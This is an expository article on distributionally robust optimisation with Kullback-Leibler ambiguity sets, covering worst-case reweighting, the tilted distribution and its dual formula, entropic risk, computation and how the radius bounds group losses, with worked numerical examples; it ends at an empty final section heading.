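# KL-divergence balls in distributionally robust optimisation and what their radius controls

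## What distributionally robust optimisation is and what a KL ball contains

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a method for choosing a model, or making some other decision, when the probability distribution of future data is uncertain. Ordinary training picks the model with the lowest average loss on one distribution, whereas DRO picks the model with the lowest worst-case average loss over a chosen set of distributions. The method developed in operations research, where the decision might be how much stock to order or how to split a portfolio, and statisticians and machine-learning researchers later adopted it. A common choice of set is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) ball, which contains every distribution whose KL divergence from a reference distribution is at most some radius. KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another, so the radius limits how much the worst-case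 distribution can differ from the reference.

### From average loss to worst-case loss

Take n training examples z₁, …, zₙ and a model with parameters θ. The loss ℓ(θ, z) is a number that grows as the model does worse on example z. Ordinary training, which statisticians call empirical risk minimisation, looks for the θ that minimises

(1/n) · [ℓ(θ, z₁) + … + ℓ(θ, zₙ)].

The average loss weights every example equally, so a group that makes up a tenth of the data gets a tenth of the weight. A model can do very badly on that group and still have a lower average loss than a model that does better on it.

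Suppose there are 100 examples, 90 from a majority group and 10 from a minority group, and only two models to choose from. For simplicity, assume each model's loss is the same on every example within a group.

| | Loss on majority | Loss on minority | Average, minority at 10% | Average, minority at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

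Ordinary training picks model A because its average loss is 0.29, compared with 0.32 for model B. But A's loss on the minority is twenty times its loss on the majority, which the average doesn't show. If the minority later makes up 30% of users, A's average loss more than doubles, while B's hardly changes.

DRO puts such changes into the training objective itself. It solves

min over θ of [ max over Q of E_Q[ℓ(θ, z)] ],

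where E_Q is the average under the distribution Q, and Q can be any member of the chosen set. Rahimian and Mehrotra, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a review of the field, read this as a game. The decision maker picks θ. Nature, which machine-learning papers tend to call the adversary, then picks the Q that makes the expected loss of that θ as large as possible. No real opponent has to exist for this to be useful, since the inner maximum is just a way of scoring each θ by its worst case.

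The set of permitted distributions is called the ambiguity set (or uncertainty set). When it is a ball, its centre is the reference distribution P, usually the training data with weight 1/n on each example. If the set contains only P, the adversary has no choice and the problem is ordinary training. If it contains every distribution on the possible outcomes, the adversary puts all its weight on the worst outcome, and the problem becomes classical robust optimisation, which ignores probabilities. Rahimian and Mehrotra place DRO between these two extremes. With a ball, changing the radius moves the problem from one extreme towards the other.

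### KL divergence and the ball around a data set

For distributions over a finite list of outcomes, the definition is

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(z) · log( Q(z) / P(z) ),

which is the average, under Q, of the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when Q and P are the same and positive otherwise.

In the example above, P gives the minority 10% and the adversary's Q gives it 30%. That makes

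KL(Q‖P) = 0.3 · log(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 · log(0.7/0.9) ≈ 0.330 − 0.176 = 0.154 nats.

So this Q lies on the edge of a ball of radius ρ = 0.154, and no distribution in the ball gives the minority a larger share. (Weighting the members of a group unevenly would increase the divergence without raising the loss, since they all have the same loss.) Model A's worst-case loss in the ball is 0.67 and model B's is 0.36, so DRO picks B. It would also pick B at a much smaller radius, because B beats A once the minority's share passes about 11.8%, where the divergence is only 0.0016 nats.

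The order of the two arguments matters. Swapping them gives

KL(P‖Q) = 0.1 · log(0.1/0.3) + 0.9 · log(0.9/0.7) ≈ 0.116 nats,

which is a modest difference, but it becomes an enormous one at the extremes. Let Q put all its weight on the minority. Then KL(Q‖P) is log 10, about 2.3 nats, while KL(P‖Q) is infinite, because P still puts weight on the majority and Q puts none there. Now let Q keep 99% of its weight on the data as they stand and put 1% on some new example that the data do not contain. This time KL(P‖Q) is tiny, about 0.01 nats, and KL(Q‖P) is infinite.

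The two orderings therefore produce different balls. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) reserve the name "KL ambiguity set" for the ball with Q first. They call the other ball, KL(P‖Q) ≤ ρ, the likelihood ambiguity set because, for discrete data, it contains all the distributions under which the observed sample has at least a given likelihood. The rest of the mathematics depends on having Q first.

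That ordering restricts the support of Q, meaning the set of outcomes to which Q gives positive probability. KL(Q‖P) is infinite whenever Q puts weight where P has none, so every Q in a ball of finite radius puts weight only where P does, a condition called absolute continuity of Q with respect to P. When P is a data set, it has weight only on the n training examples, and so does every Q in the ball. **A KL ball around a data set therefore contains only reweightings of that data set.** The adversary can triple the weight of a rare kind of patient or drop a common kind, but it cannot add new patients, alter a scan or change a diagnosis. This limits what the method can do about inputs that are missing from the training data.

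The choice of reference matters as much as the choice of divergence. If P is a smooth density fitted to the data, such as a normal distribution, Q can put weight anywhere the density does, including between and beyond the observed points. In machine learning, though, the reference is usually the raw data.

### What other balls allow

Researchers have built balls from many other measures of discrepancy, and each lets the adversary choose from a different set of distributions. The table shows how several of these measures treat the same two shifts.

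| Measure | Value when the minority goes from 10% to 30% | Value when it goes from 10% to 100% | Can Q include points outside the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(Q‖P) | 0.154 | 2.303 | No |
| KL(P‖Q) | 0.116 | Infinite | Yes |
| Chi-square | 0.444 | 9 | No |
| Total variation | 0.2 | 0.9 | Yes, unless the set excludes them |
| Wasserstein | Depends on the distances between examples | Depends on the distances between examples | Yes |

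Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It does not depend on where the moved probability lands. An adversary with a total variation radius of 0.2 can move a fifth of the total probability from the easiest examples to the single hardest one. Kuhn and colleagues point out that this resembles an old statistical model in which some fraction of a sample comes from an arbitrary contaminating source. Many papers also require Q to stay on the support of P, which again limits the adversary to reweighting.

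Chi-square divergence is the average under P of (Q/P − 1)², the squared relative change in weight. Because of the squaring, it penalises very large increases heavily. If a minority has 10% of the weight under P, raising its share to 100% rather than 30% multiplies the chi-square divergence by about 20, the KL divergence by 15 and the total variation by 4.5. For small shifts, chi-square divergence is about twice KL divergence, but it grows faster than KL as the adversary concentrates weight on fewer outcomes.

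Wasserstein balls instead use the least effort needed to reshape P into Q, as if they were two piles of sand, where effort is the amount of sand times the distance it travels (other versions use a power of the distance). *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains that a divergence such as KL lets the adversary change how likely each outcome is, while optimal transport lets it change the outcomes themselves. A Wasserstein adversary can nudge every image in a data set by a few pixels while staying within a small ball, which is why this kind of DRO is closely related to training on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a model. A KL adversary cannot alter the images, but it can make a rare group of them common, no matter how far that group lies from the others.

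The right choice of ball depends on how future data might differ from the observed data. If the mix of cases might change, a KL ball is suitable because it contains reweightings of the observed cases. Blanchet and colleagues give the intuition for why this can help a minority. When a model serves a small group badly, the adversary raises that group's weight, which gives the decision maker a reason to serve it better. If the cases themselves might look different, a KL ball around the data is unsuitable at any radius.

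### Where the method came from

The min-max approach is much older than the use of KL balls. Most accounts start with Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how many newspapers a vendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known, and chose the quantity with the best worst-case expected profit. For decades afterwards, researchers mostly described ambiguity through moments such as these. But very different distributions can share the same mean and variance, so a moment set always includes some that ample data would rule out. A ball around a distribution estimated from the data avoids this because its radius can shrink towards zero as more data arrive.

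*Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities*, by Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2011, published in *Management Science* in 2013), did much to establish such balls. It considers a finite list of scenarios and a family of divergences that includes KL and chi-square, and shows that for nearly all of them a computer can solve the robust version of a linear problem efficiently. Giuseppe Calafiore had already applied KL to portfolio selection in 2007. Hu and Hong, in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2013), then treated the KL ball on its own and allowed the reference to be discrete or continuous. They call the radius the "index of ambiguity" and P the nominal distribution. Their main result reduces the min-max problem to a single minimisation over θ and one extra number, so it is often about as hard as the problem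 without robustness. This reduction rests on an explicit formula for the worst distribution and is a large part of KL's appeal.

Control engineers had imposed the same kind of limit well before this, using KL's other name, relative entropy. In *Minimax optimal control of stochastic uncertain systems with relative entropy constraints*, Petersen, James and Dupuis (1997) designed controllers for the worst noise distribution within a relative-entropy bound of a nominal one. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent (2014) apply such a bound to a decision maker who distrusts an approximating model.

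### Sampling error and shift

People put a KL ball around their data for two reasons. These are easy to confuse because the formula is the same for both, but the right radius for each is very different.

Sampling error is the gap between a finite sample and the population it came from. A sample of 100 with ten minority members could easily come from a population where the true share is 8% or 14%. A ball that guards against sampling error only has to contain the plausible populations, and a larger sample leaves fewer of them. Ben-Tal and colleagues give a radius for data that fall into a fixed number of categories. With two categories and a sample of size n, the ball of radius 3.84/(2n) is approximately a 95% confidence set for the true shares. At n = 100 the radius is 0.019 nats, and the adversary can raise the minority share from 10% to about 16%. At n = 10,000 the radius is 0.00019 nats,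 and the adversary can raise the share only to 10.6%.

This interpretation requires categorical data. If the data are continuous, the true distribution gives zero probability to any exact training point, so it lies outside every KL ball around the sample. Blanchet and colleagues raise this difficulty. For most machine-learning data, the radius therefore needs a statistical justification other than that the ball probably contains the true distribution.

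Shift is a real difference between the population that supplied the data and the one that the model meets in use. If a model is trained at a hospital where the minority makes up 10% of patients and then used at one where it makes up 30%, the radius needed to cover that change is 0.154 nats. This is eight times the confidence radius at n = 100 and 800 times that at n = 10,000. It stays at 0.154 even with a million examples, because more data from the first hospital provide no information about the second hospital's patients. Blanchet and colleagues say that the radius for shift may depend on the decision maker's attitude to risk as well as the sample size, and that choosing it is "not purely a statistical problem".

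They also separate both of these from contamination, where the errors are already in the training data. The natural remedy for contamination is classical robust statistics, which looks for a favourable correction of the data, whereas DRO assumes that future data will be unfavourable. DRO's adversary puts more weight on examples with high loss, so it will tend to emphasise the mislabelled ones.

The two motives lead to different models even with unlimited data. If the radius shrinks at a suitable rate as n grows, DRO converges to the answer that ordinary training would give if it knew the true distribution. With a fixed radius, it converges instead to the model with the best worst-case performance over a ball around the true distribution. In the small example, if the true minority share is 10% and the sample keeps reflecting it, the 95% confidence radius drops below 0.0016 at about 1,200 examples,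 and from then on DRO returns to model A. With the radius fixed at 0.154, it stays with B however much data is added. A radius taken from the confidence formula therefore gives less protection against shift as more data is collected.

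## How the worst distribution in the ball is found

For a fixed model, the adversary chooses the distribution Q with the highest expected loss among those with KL(Q‖P) at most ρ. Q has a separate weight for every training example, and infinitely many unknowns if P is continuous, but using KL gives an explicit solution that has only one unknown number, the temperature τ. The worst distribution multiplies the weight of each example by a factor proportional to exp(loss/τ), and the radius ρ determines τ.

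### The Lagrangian and the tilted distribution

Hold θ fixed and write ℓ(z) for the loss on z. Hu and Hong begin by replacing Q with the density ratio r(z) = Q(z)/P(z), which is the factor by which the adversary multiplies the weight of z. Everything in the problem then becomes an average under P. The expected loss E_Q[ℓ] equals E_P[r·ℓ], the divergence KL(Q‖P) equals E_P[r·log r], and the weights of Q sum to one exactly when E_P[r] = 1. The adversary's problem is now to

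maximise E_P[r·ℓ] subject to E_P[r·log r] ≤ ρ, E_P[r] = 1 and r ≥ 0.

The objective is linear in r, and the permitted ratios form a convex set because r·log r is convex. Any local maximum is therefore a global maximum.

The method of Lagrange multipliers replaces each constraint with a charge for breaking it. Here τ ≥ 0 is the multiplier on the KL limit, and μ, which can have either sign, is the multiplier on normalisation (the weights summing to one):

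L(r, τ, μ) = E_P[r·ℓ] − τ·(E_P[r·log r] − ρ) − μ·(E_P[r] − 1).

No term in L links the ratio at one outcome to the ratio at another, so each r(z) can be optimised separately. For τ > 0, setting the derivative with respect to r(z) to zero gives

ℓ(z) − τ·(log r(z) + 1) − μ = 0,

and therefore

r(z) = exp(ℓ(z)/τ) · exp(−1 − μ/τ).

The second derivative is −τ/r(z), which is negative, so this is a maximum. The solution is always positive, so the condition r ≥ 0 needs no multiplier. The second factor is the same for every outcome and only rescales the weights. Choosing μ so that E_P[r] = 1 turns the expression into

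r(z) = exp(ℓ(z)/τ) / E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)].

This reweighting is exponential tilting. Examples with equal losses get equal density ratios, and two examples whose losses differ by τ get ratios that differ by a factor of e, about 2.72. Adding the same constant to every loss doesn't change the ratios, because the constant cancels.

Hu and Hong point out that the tilted distribution has a smooth density whenever P and the loss are smooth. In many other robust problems, the worst distribution is concentrated on a few points even when the reference is continuous. When the problem uses rewards instead of losses, the worst distribution is the one with the lowest average reward, so the signs flip and the weights are proportional to exp(−reward/τ). *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* (2024) uses this form of the Lagrangian to find the worst expected reward of a decision rule.

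### Four equally likely losses

Suppose a model has losses of 0, 1, 2 and 4 on four equally likely examples, so that its ordinary average loss is 1.75. At τ = 2, the values of exp(ℓ/2) are 1, 1.649, 2.718 and 7.389, and they add up to 12.756. Dividing each by the total gives the adversary's weights: 0.078, 0.129, 0.213 and 0.579. (The equal weights under P cancel.) The expected loss under these weights is

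0.129·1 + 0.213·2 + 0.579·4 ≈ 2.87,

and their divergence from equal weights is about 0.277 nats. The same calculation at other temperatures gives the rest of the table.

| τ | Weight on loss 0 | Weight on loss 1 | Weight on loss 2 | Weight on loss 4 | KL(Q‖P) | Expected loss under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (Q = P) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.193 | 0.248 | 0.409 | 0.072 | 2.32 |
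| 2 | 0.078 | 0.129 | 0.213 | 0.579 | 0.277 | 2.87 |
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.041 | 0.112 | 0.831 | 0.791 | 3.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.979 | 1.276 | 3.96 |

Each row shows the worst distribution in the ball whose radius equals the KL in that row. For example, when ρ = 0.277, no permitted reweighting gives an average above 2.87.

In the table, the weight of the example with loss 2 falls slightly at τ = 4 and then steeply as τ decreases, even though its loss is above the ordinary average. An example gains weight only if its loss exceeds τ·log E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)], which is already 2.03 at τ = 4. This threshold rises towards the largest loss as τ falls, so a stronger adversary takes weight away from moderately hard examples as well as easy ones.

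### From a min-max problem to a single minimisation

The weights solve the adversary's problem for a given τ, but the radius is what the user chooses. To connect the two, take the logarithm of the tilted ratio and average it under Q:

KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[ℓ]/τ − log E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)].

Multiplying by τ and rearranging gives

E_Q[ℓ] − τ·KL(Q‖P) = τ·log E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)].

The left side is the Lagrangian at its maximum, apart from the term τρ. Putting that term back gives a function of τ alone, the dual function:

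g(τ) = τρ + τ·log E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)].

For every τ > 0, g(τ) is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Any Q in the ball has KL(Q‖P) ≤ ρ, so the charge τ·(ρ − KL(Q‖P)) can only add to its expected loss, and g(τ) is the largest total that any distribution can reach. The tightest of these bounds is the smallest one. Differentiating g gives

g′(τ) = ρ − KL(Q_τ‖P),

where Q_τ is the tilted distribution at temperature τ. So at the lowest point of g the tilted distribution lies exactly on the edge of the ball, the charge is zero, and the bound equals the expected loss of a distribution that the adversary can actually choose. Hence

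max over Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ ρ of E_Q[ℓ] = min over τ > 0 of { τρ + τ·log E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)] }.

For the four losses and ρ = 0.277, the dual function takes these values:

| τ | τρ | τ·log E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)] | g(τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 3.32 | 3.46 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 2.80 | 3.08 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 2.32 | 2.87 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 2.13 | 2.96 |
| 4 | 1.11 | 2.03 | 3.14 |

The minimum is at τ = 2, where g equals the 2.87 that the weights gave directly.

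This matters because of what it does to training. Min-max problems are awkward: each candidate θ needs its own search for the worst distribution, and alternating steps by the two players can cycle without settling. With the inner maximum rewritten as a minimum, both searches go in the same direction and merge into one:

min over θ and τ > 0 of τρ + τ·log( (1/n)·[exp(ℓ(θ, z₁)/τ) + … + exp(ℓ(θ, zₙ)/τ)] ).

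The n adversarial weights no longer appear in the objective, but they reappear in its gradient with respect to θ, which is the average of the examples' loss gradients under the tilted weights. A gradient step is therefore an ordinary one in which examples with higher loss count for more.

### When the formula is exact, and when the problem is convex

The equality between the maximum and the minimum is called strong duality. It holds for a deep network as well as for a linear model because it concerns only the adversary's problem, with θ fixed. By Slater's condition, a convex problem has no gap if some candidate strictly satisfies the inequality constraint, as P does for any ρ > 0. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) gives a short proof along these lines for finite data. It also checks the case ρ = 0, where the formula still gives the right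 answer in the limit as τ goes to infinity.

For a general reference distribution, Hu and Hong also require the average E_P[exp(s·ℓ)] to be finite for some s > 0, which rules out heavy-tailed losses. Any finite data set with finite losses meets this condition. When the radius is large enough for saturation, the minimum over τ is approached as τ goes to zero, instead of being reached at a positive value. The formula still gives the correct worst-case loss as a limit.

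Hu and Hong show that if ℓ(θ, z) is convex in θ for every z, as in linear or logistic regression, the combined objective is convex in θ and τ together. For any fixed ratio r, the Lagrangian is a weighted sum of convex losses plus a term linear in τ, so it is convex, and the maximum of a family of convex functions is also convex. A standard solver can then find the global minimum. Neural network losses are not convex in the parameters, so minimising the combined objective is as hard as ordinary training, and gradient descent may stop at a solution that is only locally good.

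The result isn't peculiar to KL. Chouzenoux, Gérard and Pesquet (2019), in *General Risk Measures for Robust Machine Learning*, prove it for a whole family of divergences, with one difference: the minimisation generally keeps both multipliers. For KL the version with both is

μ + τρ + τ·E_P[exp((ℓ − μ)/τ − 1)],

and minimising it over μ gives back the formula with the logarithm. Kuhn and colleagues derive the dual in the two-multiplier form first, apart from a shift in μ, and then eliminate the extra variable.

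The practical advantage of the longer form is that it is a plain average over examples, so a random batch gives an unbiased estimate of it. The logarithm of a batch average, by contrast, tends to fall below the logarithm of the full average. Estimates based only on small batches will therefore understate the worst case, particularly at low temperatures, where a few examples dominate the sum.

### What the temperature measures

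The Lagrange multiplier τ is the minimum increase in expected loss, per nat of added divergence, for which the adversary moves further from P. At τ = 2, for example, a further small departure from P must raise the expected loss by at least 2 per nat.

The optimal τ is also the slope of the worst-case loss as a function of the radius ρ. For a fixed τ, the dual function is a straight line in ρ with slope τ. At each ρ, the worst-case loss is the lowest value among these lines, and where it touches a line it has that line's slope. With the four losses, raising ρ from 0.277 to 0.287 should add about 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 to the worst-case mean, and a direct calculation gives 0.0198.

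The minimum of a set of straight lines is always a concave function, so each additional nat of radius raises the worst-case mean by less than the one before. In the table of weights, the worst-case mean rises by about 2.7 per nat between the rows for τ = 4 and τ = 2, by 1.4 between τ = 2 and τ = 1, and by 0.75 between τ = 1 and τ = 0.5. Each of these average slopes lies between the values of τ for its two rows.

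One case has a closed form. When the loss is linear in the data and P is a normal distribution, Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst distribution is also normal, with the same covariance and a shifted mean. If σ is the standard deviation of the loss under P, then

worst-case mean = ordinary mean + σ·√(2ρ), with τ = σ/√(2ρ).

A radius of 0.02 nats shifts the mean loss by 0.2 standard deviations, and a radius of 0.5 nats shifts it by one. The derivative of the first expression with respect to ρ is σ/√(2ρ), which equals τ, as expected. It is infinite at ρ = 0, so a given increase in radius has the largest effect when it starts from zero.

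Because τ is measured in loss per nat, it depends on the model as well as on the radius. In the majority-minority example, the worst distribution at ρ = 0.154 triples the minority's share for both models. To produce that same reweighting, the temperature has to be 1.41 for model A, whose group losses differ by 1.9, and only 0.148 for model B, whose group losses differ by 0.2. An extra 0.01 nats would add about 0.014 to A's worst-case loss and about 0.0015 to B's. During training the losses change at every step, so with the radius fixed the temperature has to change with them. (Training with τ held fixed instead is a different method.)

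### The variational formula and entropic risk

The term τ·log E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)] has a meaning of its own, through an identity that probabilists call the Donsker-Varadhan formula. For any function f of the data with a finite exponential average,

log E_P[exp(f)] = max over Q of { E_Q[f] − KL(Q‖P) }.

Setting f = ℓ/τ and multiplying by τ gives

τ·log E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)] = max over Q of { E_Q[ℓ] − τ·KL(Q‖P) }.

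Here the adversary can choose any distribution at all but pays τ for each nat. The proof takes one line. Writing out the definition of KL shows that, for every Q with finite KL(Q‖P),

E_Q[ℓ] − τ·KL(Q‖P) = τ·log E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)] − τ·KL(Q‖Q_τ).

The last term is never positive, and it is zero only when Q is the tilted distribution Q_τ. So Q_τ is the unique maximiser, and for any other Q the size of the last term is exactly how far it falls below the maximum.

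With the same four losses and ρ = 0.277, the adversary could raise the weight of the worst example and cut the other three equally, instead of tilting. The ball then allows a weight of about 0.602 on the worst example, more than the 0.579 under the tilt, but the expected loss is only 2.81, which is 0.067 lower than under the tilt. This difference is τ = 2 times the divergence of these weights from the tilted ones, 0.034 nats. Equal cuts produce a lower expected loss for the same radius because they remove too much weight from the example with loss 2 and too little from the one with loss 0.

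In finance, τ·log E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)] is called the entropic risk measure. It tends to the average loss as τ goes to infinity and to the largest loss as τ goes to zero. It was first used to describe attitudes to risk. If a person's displeasure at a loss grows like exp(ℓ/τ), it is the certain loss they would find as bad as the random loss ℓ. By the variational formula, it also describes someone who is indifferent to risk but doubts P, and who guards against alternative distributions with a penalty of τ per nat of divergence from P. Both people make the same decisions, so nobody can tell from their choices whether they dislike risk or distrust the model. Kuhn and colleagues also cite a result by Kupper and Schachermayer (2009) that, apart from the plain average, this is the only relevant risk measure of its type that can be computed stage by stage, with the risk at one stage serving as the loss at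 the stage before. It is therefore common in control problems that unfold over time.

Adding τρ to the entropic risk and minimising over τ gives the worst-case mean loss over the ball, known in finance as the entropic value-at-risk. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) defines it at level α as the worst-case mean over a KL ball of radius −log α. If this worst-case mean is at most c, then for some τ the average of exp((ℓ − c)/τ) under P is at most α, and Markov's inequality implies that the loss reaches c with probability at most α under P. With a radius of log 20, about 3.0 nats, the probability under P that the loss reaches the worst-case mean is therefore at most 5%. Hu and Hong found the same correspondence between the KL ball and a standard conservative approximation for constraints that must hold with high probability. The guarantee is loose, but it requires no assumption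 about the shape of the loss distribution beyond a finite exponential average.

Scaling the losses affects the risk differently depending on whether the radius or the temperature is fixed. Chouzenoux and colleagues note that the worst case over a ball is a coherent risk measure, so doubling every loss doubles the risk. With the radius fixed at 0.277, doubling the four losses raises the worst-case mean from 2.87 to 5.74, and the adversary's weights stay the same because τ doubles too. Entropic risk at a fixed τ is convex but not coherent. At τ = 2, the same doubling raises it from 2.32 to 5.60, which is more than double.

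### Computing the solution

For a fixed model, finding the worst distribution takes a one-dimensional search. KL(Q_τ‖P) falls steadily as τ rises (unless all the losses are equal), so a program can try a temperature, compute the tilted weights, and raise τ if their divergence exceeds ρ or lower it if the divergence is below ρ. Each try requires one exponential per example. Exponentials overflow at low temperatures, so programs usually subtract the largest loss from all the losses first, which leaves the weights unchanged.

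The search is fast enough to repeat throughout the training of a language model. Jin and colleagues cut each of a model's responses into spans, treat the spans as the examples, and solve for the temperature again on every batch of 256 responses. They hold the spans' weights constant while computing the gradient. A full run took 11 hours 41 minutes. Their chi-square variant, which replaces the search with a formula based on the mean and variance of the losses, took 11 hours 36 minutes, so the search seems to have added very little time.

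When θ is a decision such as an order quantity, standard optimisation software can solve the whole problem at once, to within numerical tolerance. *Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications* (Kocuk, 2020) does this with the exponential cone, the set of triples (x₁, x₂, x₃) with x₂ > 0 and x₁ ≥ x₂·exp(x₃/x₂), together with its limit points. Some commercial solvers let users require that a triple lie in this cone. If an example has weight p under P and q under Q, then q·log(q/p) ≤ δ holds exactly when (p, q, −δ) lies in the cone. The KL limit therefore becomes one cone constraint per example, each with its own δ, and a constraint that the δ's sum to at most ρ.

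Taking the dual of that problem gives a minimisation over the decision, τ, μ and some auxiliary variables. This is the two-multiplier formula in a form the solver accepts. Kocuk used the commercial package MOSEK to solve it for two textbook problems, choosing how many newspapers to order and choosing where to open facilities. Both involve whole-number decisions, which a mixed-integer conic solver can handle but gradient methods cannot handle directly.

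The problem also stays manageable in size. Chouzenoux and colleagues used their own algorithm to train a logistic classifier on radar data with 210 training examples. The KL ball needed 210 constraints, one for each example, whereas a Wasserstein ball needed 44,100, one for each ordered pair, and the KL version ran faster. Conic software needs the loss to have a suitable form, such as a maximum of linear functions. Neural networks have no such form, so training them relies on the temperature search or on gradient steps in θ and τ together.

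## How the radius limits the adversary, and when it collapses onto single examples

A radius of 0.1 or 2 nats is hard to interpret by itself. A small radius corresponds to a number of standard deviations of the loss, and a larger one corresponds to the size of the smallest group that can take all of the adversary's weight. On a data set of n examples, increasing the radius beyond log n, or sometimes beyond a smaller value, has no effect.

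### Small radii and the standard deviation

Write β = 1/τ, so that β = 0 means no tilting, and let ψ(β) = log E_P[exp(βℓ)]. The first three derivatives of ψ at zero are the mean of the loss, its variance, and its third central moment κ₃, which measures skewness. Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, uses these to work out what happens as the radius shrinks. The expected loss under the tilted distribution is ψ′(β), and its divergence from P is βψ′(β) − ψ(β). Expanding both in powers of β gives

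E_Q[ℓ] = mean + β·variance + ½β²·κ₃ + …

KL(Q‖P) = ½β²·variance + ⅓β³·κ₃ + …

To leading order, the adversary's gain is proportional to β and its cost is proportional to β². Setting the cost equal to ρ gives β ≈ √(2ρ/variance), and therefore

worst-case loss ≈ mean + √(2ρ·variance).

The next term is κ₃·ρ/(3·variance). For a normally distributed loss, κ₃ and all higher terms are zero, so the approximation is exact and agrees with Kuhn and colleagues' closed form.

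When the radius ρ is small, DRO roughly minimises the mean loss plus √(2ρ) times the standard deviation of the loss. In the majority-minority example, model A has the lower mean loss, but its standard deviation is 0.57, compared with 0.06 for model B. Under this approximation, DRO switches from A to B at ρ = 0.0017, and the exact figure is 0.0016.

The four losses from the previous section (0, 1, 2 and 4, equally likely) have a mean of 1.75 and a variance of 2.19. They illustrate how large the radius can get before the approximation becomes inaccurate.

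| ρ | Exact worst case | mean + √(2ρ·variance) | With the skewness term added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.072 | 2.32 | 2.31 | 2.33 |
| 0.277 | 2.87 | 2.85 | 2.91 |
| 0.791 | 3.59 | 3.61 | 3.78 |
| 1.276 | 3.96 | 4.11 | 4.39 |

The last row is impossible, since no reweighting of these losses can average more than 4. Adding the skewness term helps only at the smallest radius. According to *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2026), the approximation corresponds to multiplying each example's weight under P by 1 + √(2ρ/variance)·(loss − mean). This factor is linear in the loss, whereas the true tilt is exponential. For the easiest of the four examples, it makes the weight negative once ρ passes 0.36.

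Gotoh and colleagues also derive the corresponding quantity for other balls. For every smooth divergence it is the standard deviation times a constant, so KL and chi-square balls are nearly interchangeable at small radii, once their radii are rescaled to match. For total variation it is half the difference between the largest and smallest losses. Choosing a ball therefore means choosing which kind of spread to reduce, and a decision that does well on one measure of spread can do worse than the ordinary solution on another.

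In earlier work, *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, the same three researchers, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), examined how this reduction in spread affects average performance. They penalised the adversary for divergence instead of capping it, and estimated performance on new data by resampling. For a logistic regression on 569 breast cancer cases, a modest amount of robustness improved the average log-likelihood by 1.1% and cut its variance by 33%. For a portfolio of ten assets, every level of robustness lowered the expected utility, but one setting lowered it by only 0.07% while cutting the variance by 42%. They prove that when the objective is concave and the amount of robustness is small, the variance typically falls by almost an order of magnitude more than the mean.

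Lam's main result concerns losses that depend on many draws from one unknown distribution, such as the waiting time of the hundredth customer in a queue. The adversary has to choose a single distribution for all the draws, which makes the problem non-convex. The square-root formula still holds, but it uses the standard deviation of a function of a single draw instead of the standard deviation of the loss. The function's value at x is the expected loss given that one draw equals x, summed over every position that draw could have in the sequence. Simulation can estimate this standard deviation.

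How small the radius must be for the formula to work depends on the skewness of the loss, and rare groups make losses very skewed. Suppose 1% of examples have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0. At ρ = 0.144, the true worst-case expected loss is 0.10, but the formula gives 0.063. For questions about rare groups, it is better to calculate directly the KL divergence needed to give the group more weight.

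### What it costs to enlarge a group

Suppose a group has share α under P and the adversary raises its share to s. The cheapest way is to scale all the group's members up by one factor and everyone else down by another, which costs

s·log(s/α) + (1 − s)·log((1 − s)/(1 − α)) nats.

If the adversary moves all its weight onto the group, s is 1 and every member's weight rises by a factor of 1/α. The log of the ratio is then log(1/α) wherever Q has any weight, so the KL divergence is also log(1/α).

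| Share under P | Cost of raising it to 10% | To 30% | To 50% | To 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.78 | 1.61 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.37 | 1.46 | 2.76 | 6.91 |

The first increases in a group's weight use little of the radius. Making a 1% group ten times as common takes only 0.14 nats, about the same as raising a 10% group to 30%. Raising that 1% group from half of the total weight to all of it takes another 3 nats. Rarity also has a limited effect, because it enters the divergence through a logarithm. Starting from 0.1% instead of 1% adds at most 2.3 nats.

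A radius ρ lets the adversary put all its weight on any group that makes up at least exp(−ρ) of the data. This threshold is 61% at ρ = 0.5, 37% at ρ = 1, 14% at ρ = 2 and 5% at ρ = 3. The worst-case loss is therefore at least as high as the average loss of every such group. If training brings the worst-case loss down to W, no such group, labelled or not, has an average loss above W.

Smaller groups get a weaker guarantee. If losses are never negative and the adversary can raise a group's share to s, the group's average loss is at most W/s, where W is the worst-case average loss over the ball. At ρ = 0.144, the adversary can raise a 1% group's share to 10%, so the group's average loss is at most 10W. Without the ball, the bound would be 100 times the ordinary average loss. Even a small radius therefore tightens the guarantee considerably, provided that W is not much larger than the ordinary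 average.

Pinsker's inequality also gives a limit that holds for groups of any size, since no distribution in the ball changes the probability of any event by more than √(ρ/2). *Computing Monetary Risk Measures in Linear Time* (2026) uses a total variation ball of this size to define a risk measure. The limit is loose for rare groups. At ρ = 0.144, it allows a rise of 27 percentage points, but a 1% group can rise by only 9.

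### Conditional and entropic value-at-risk

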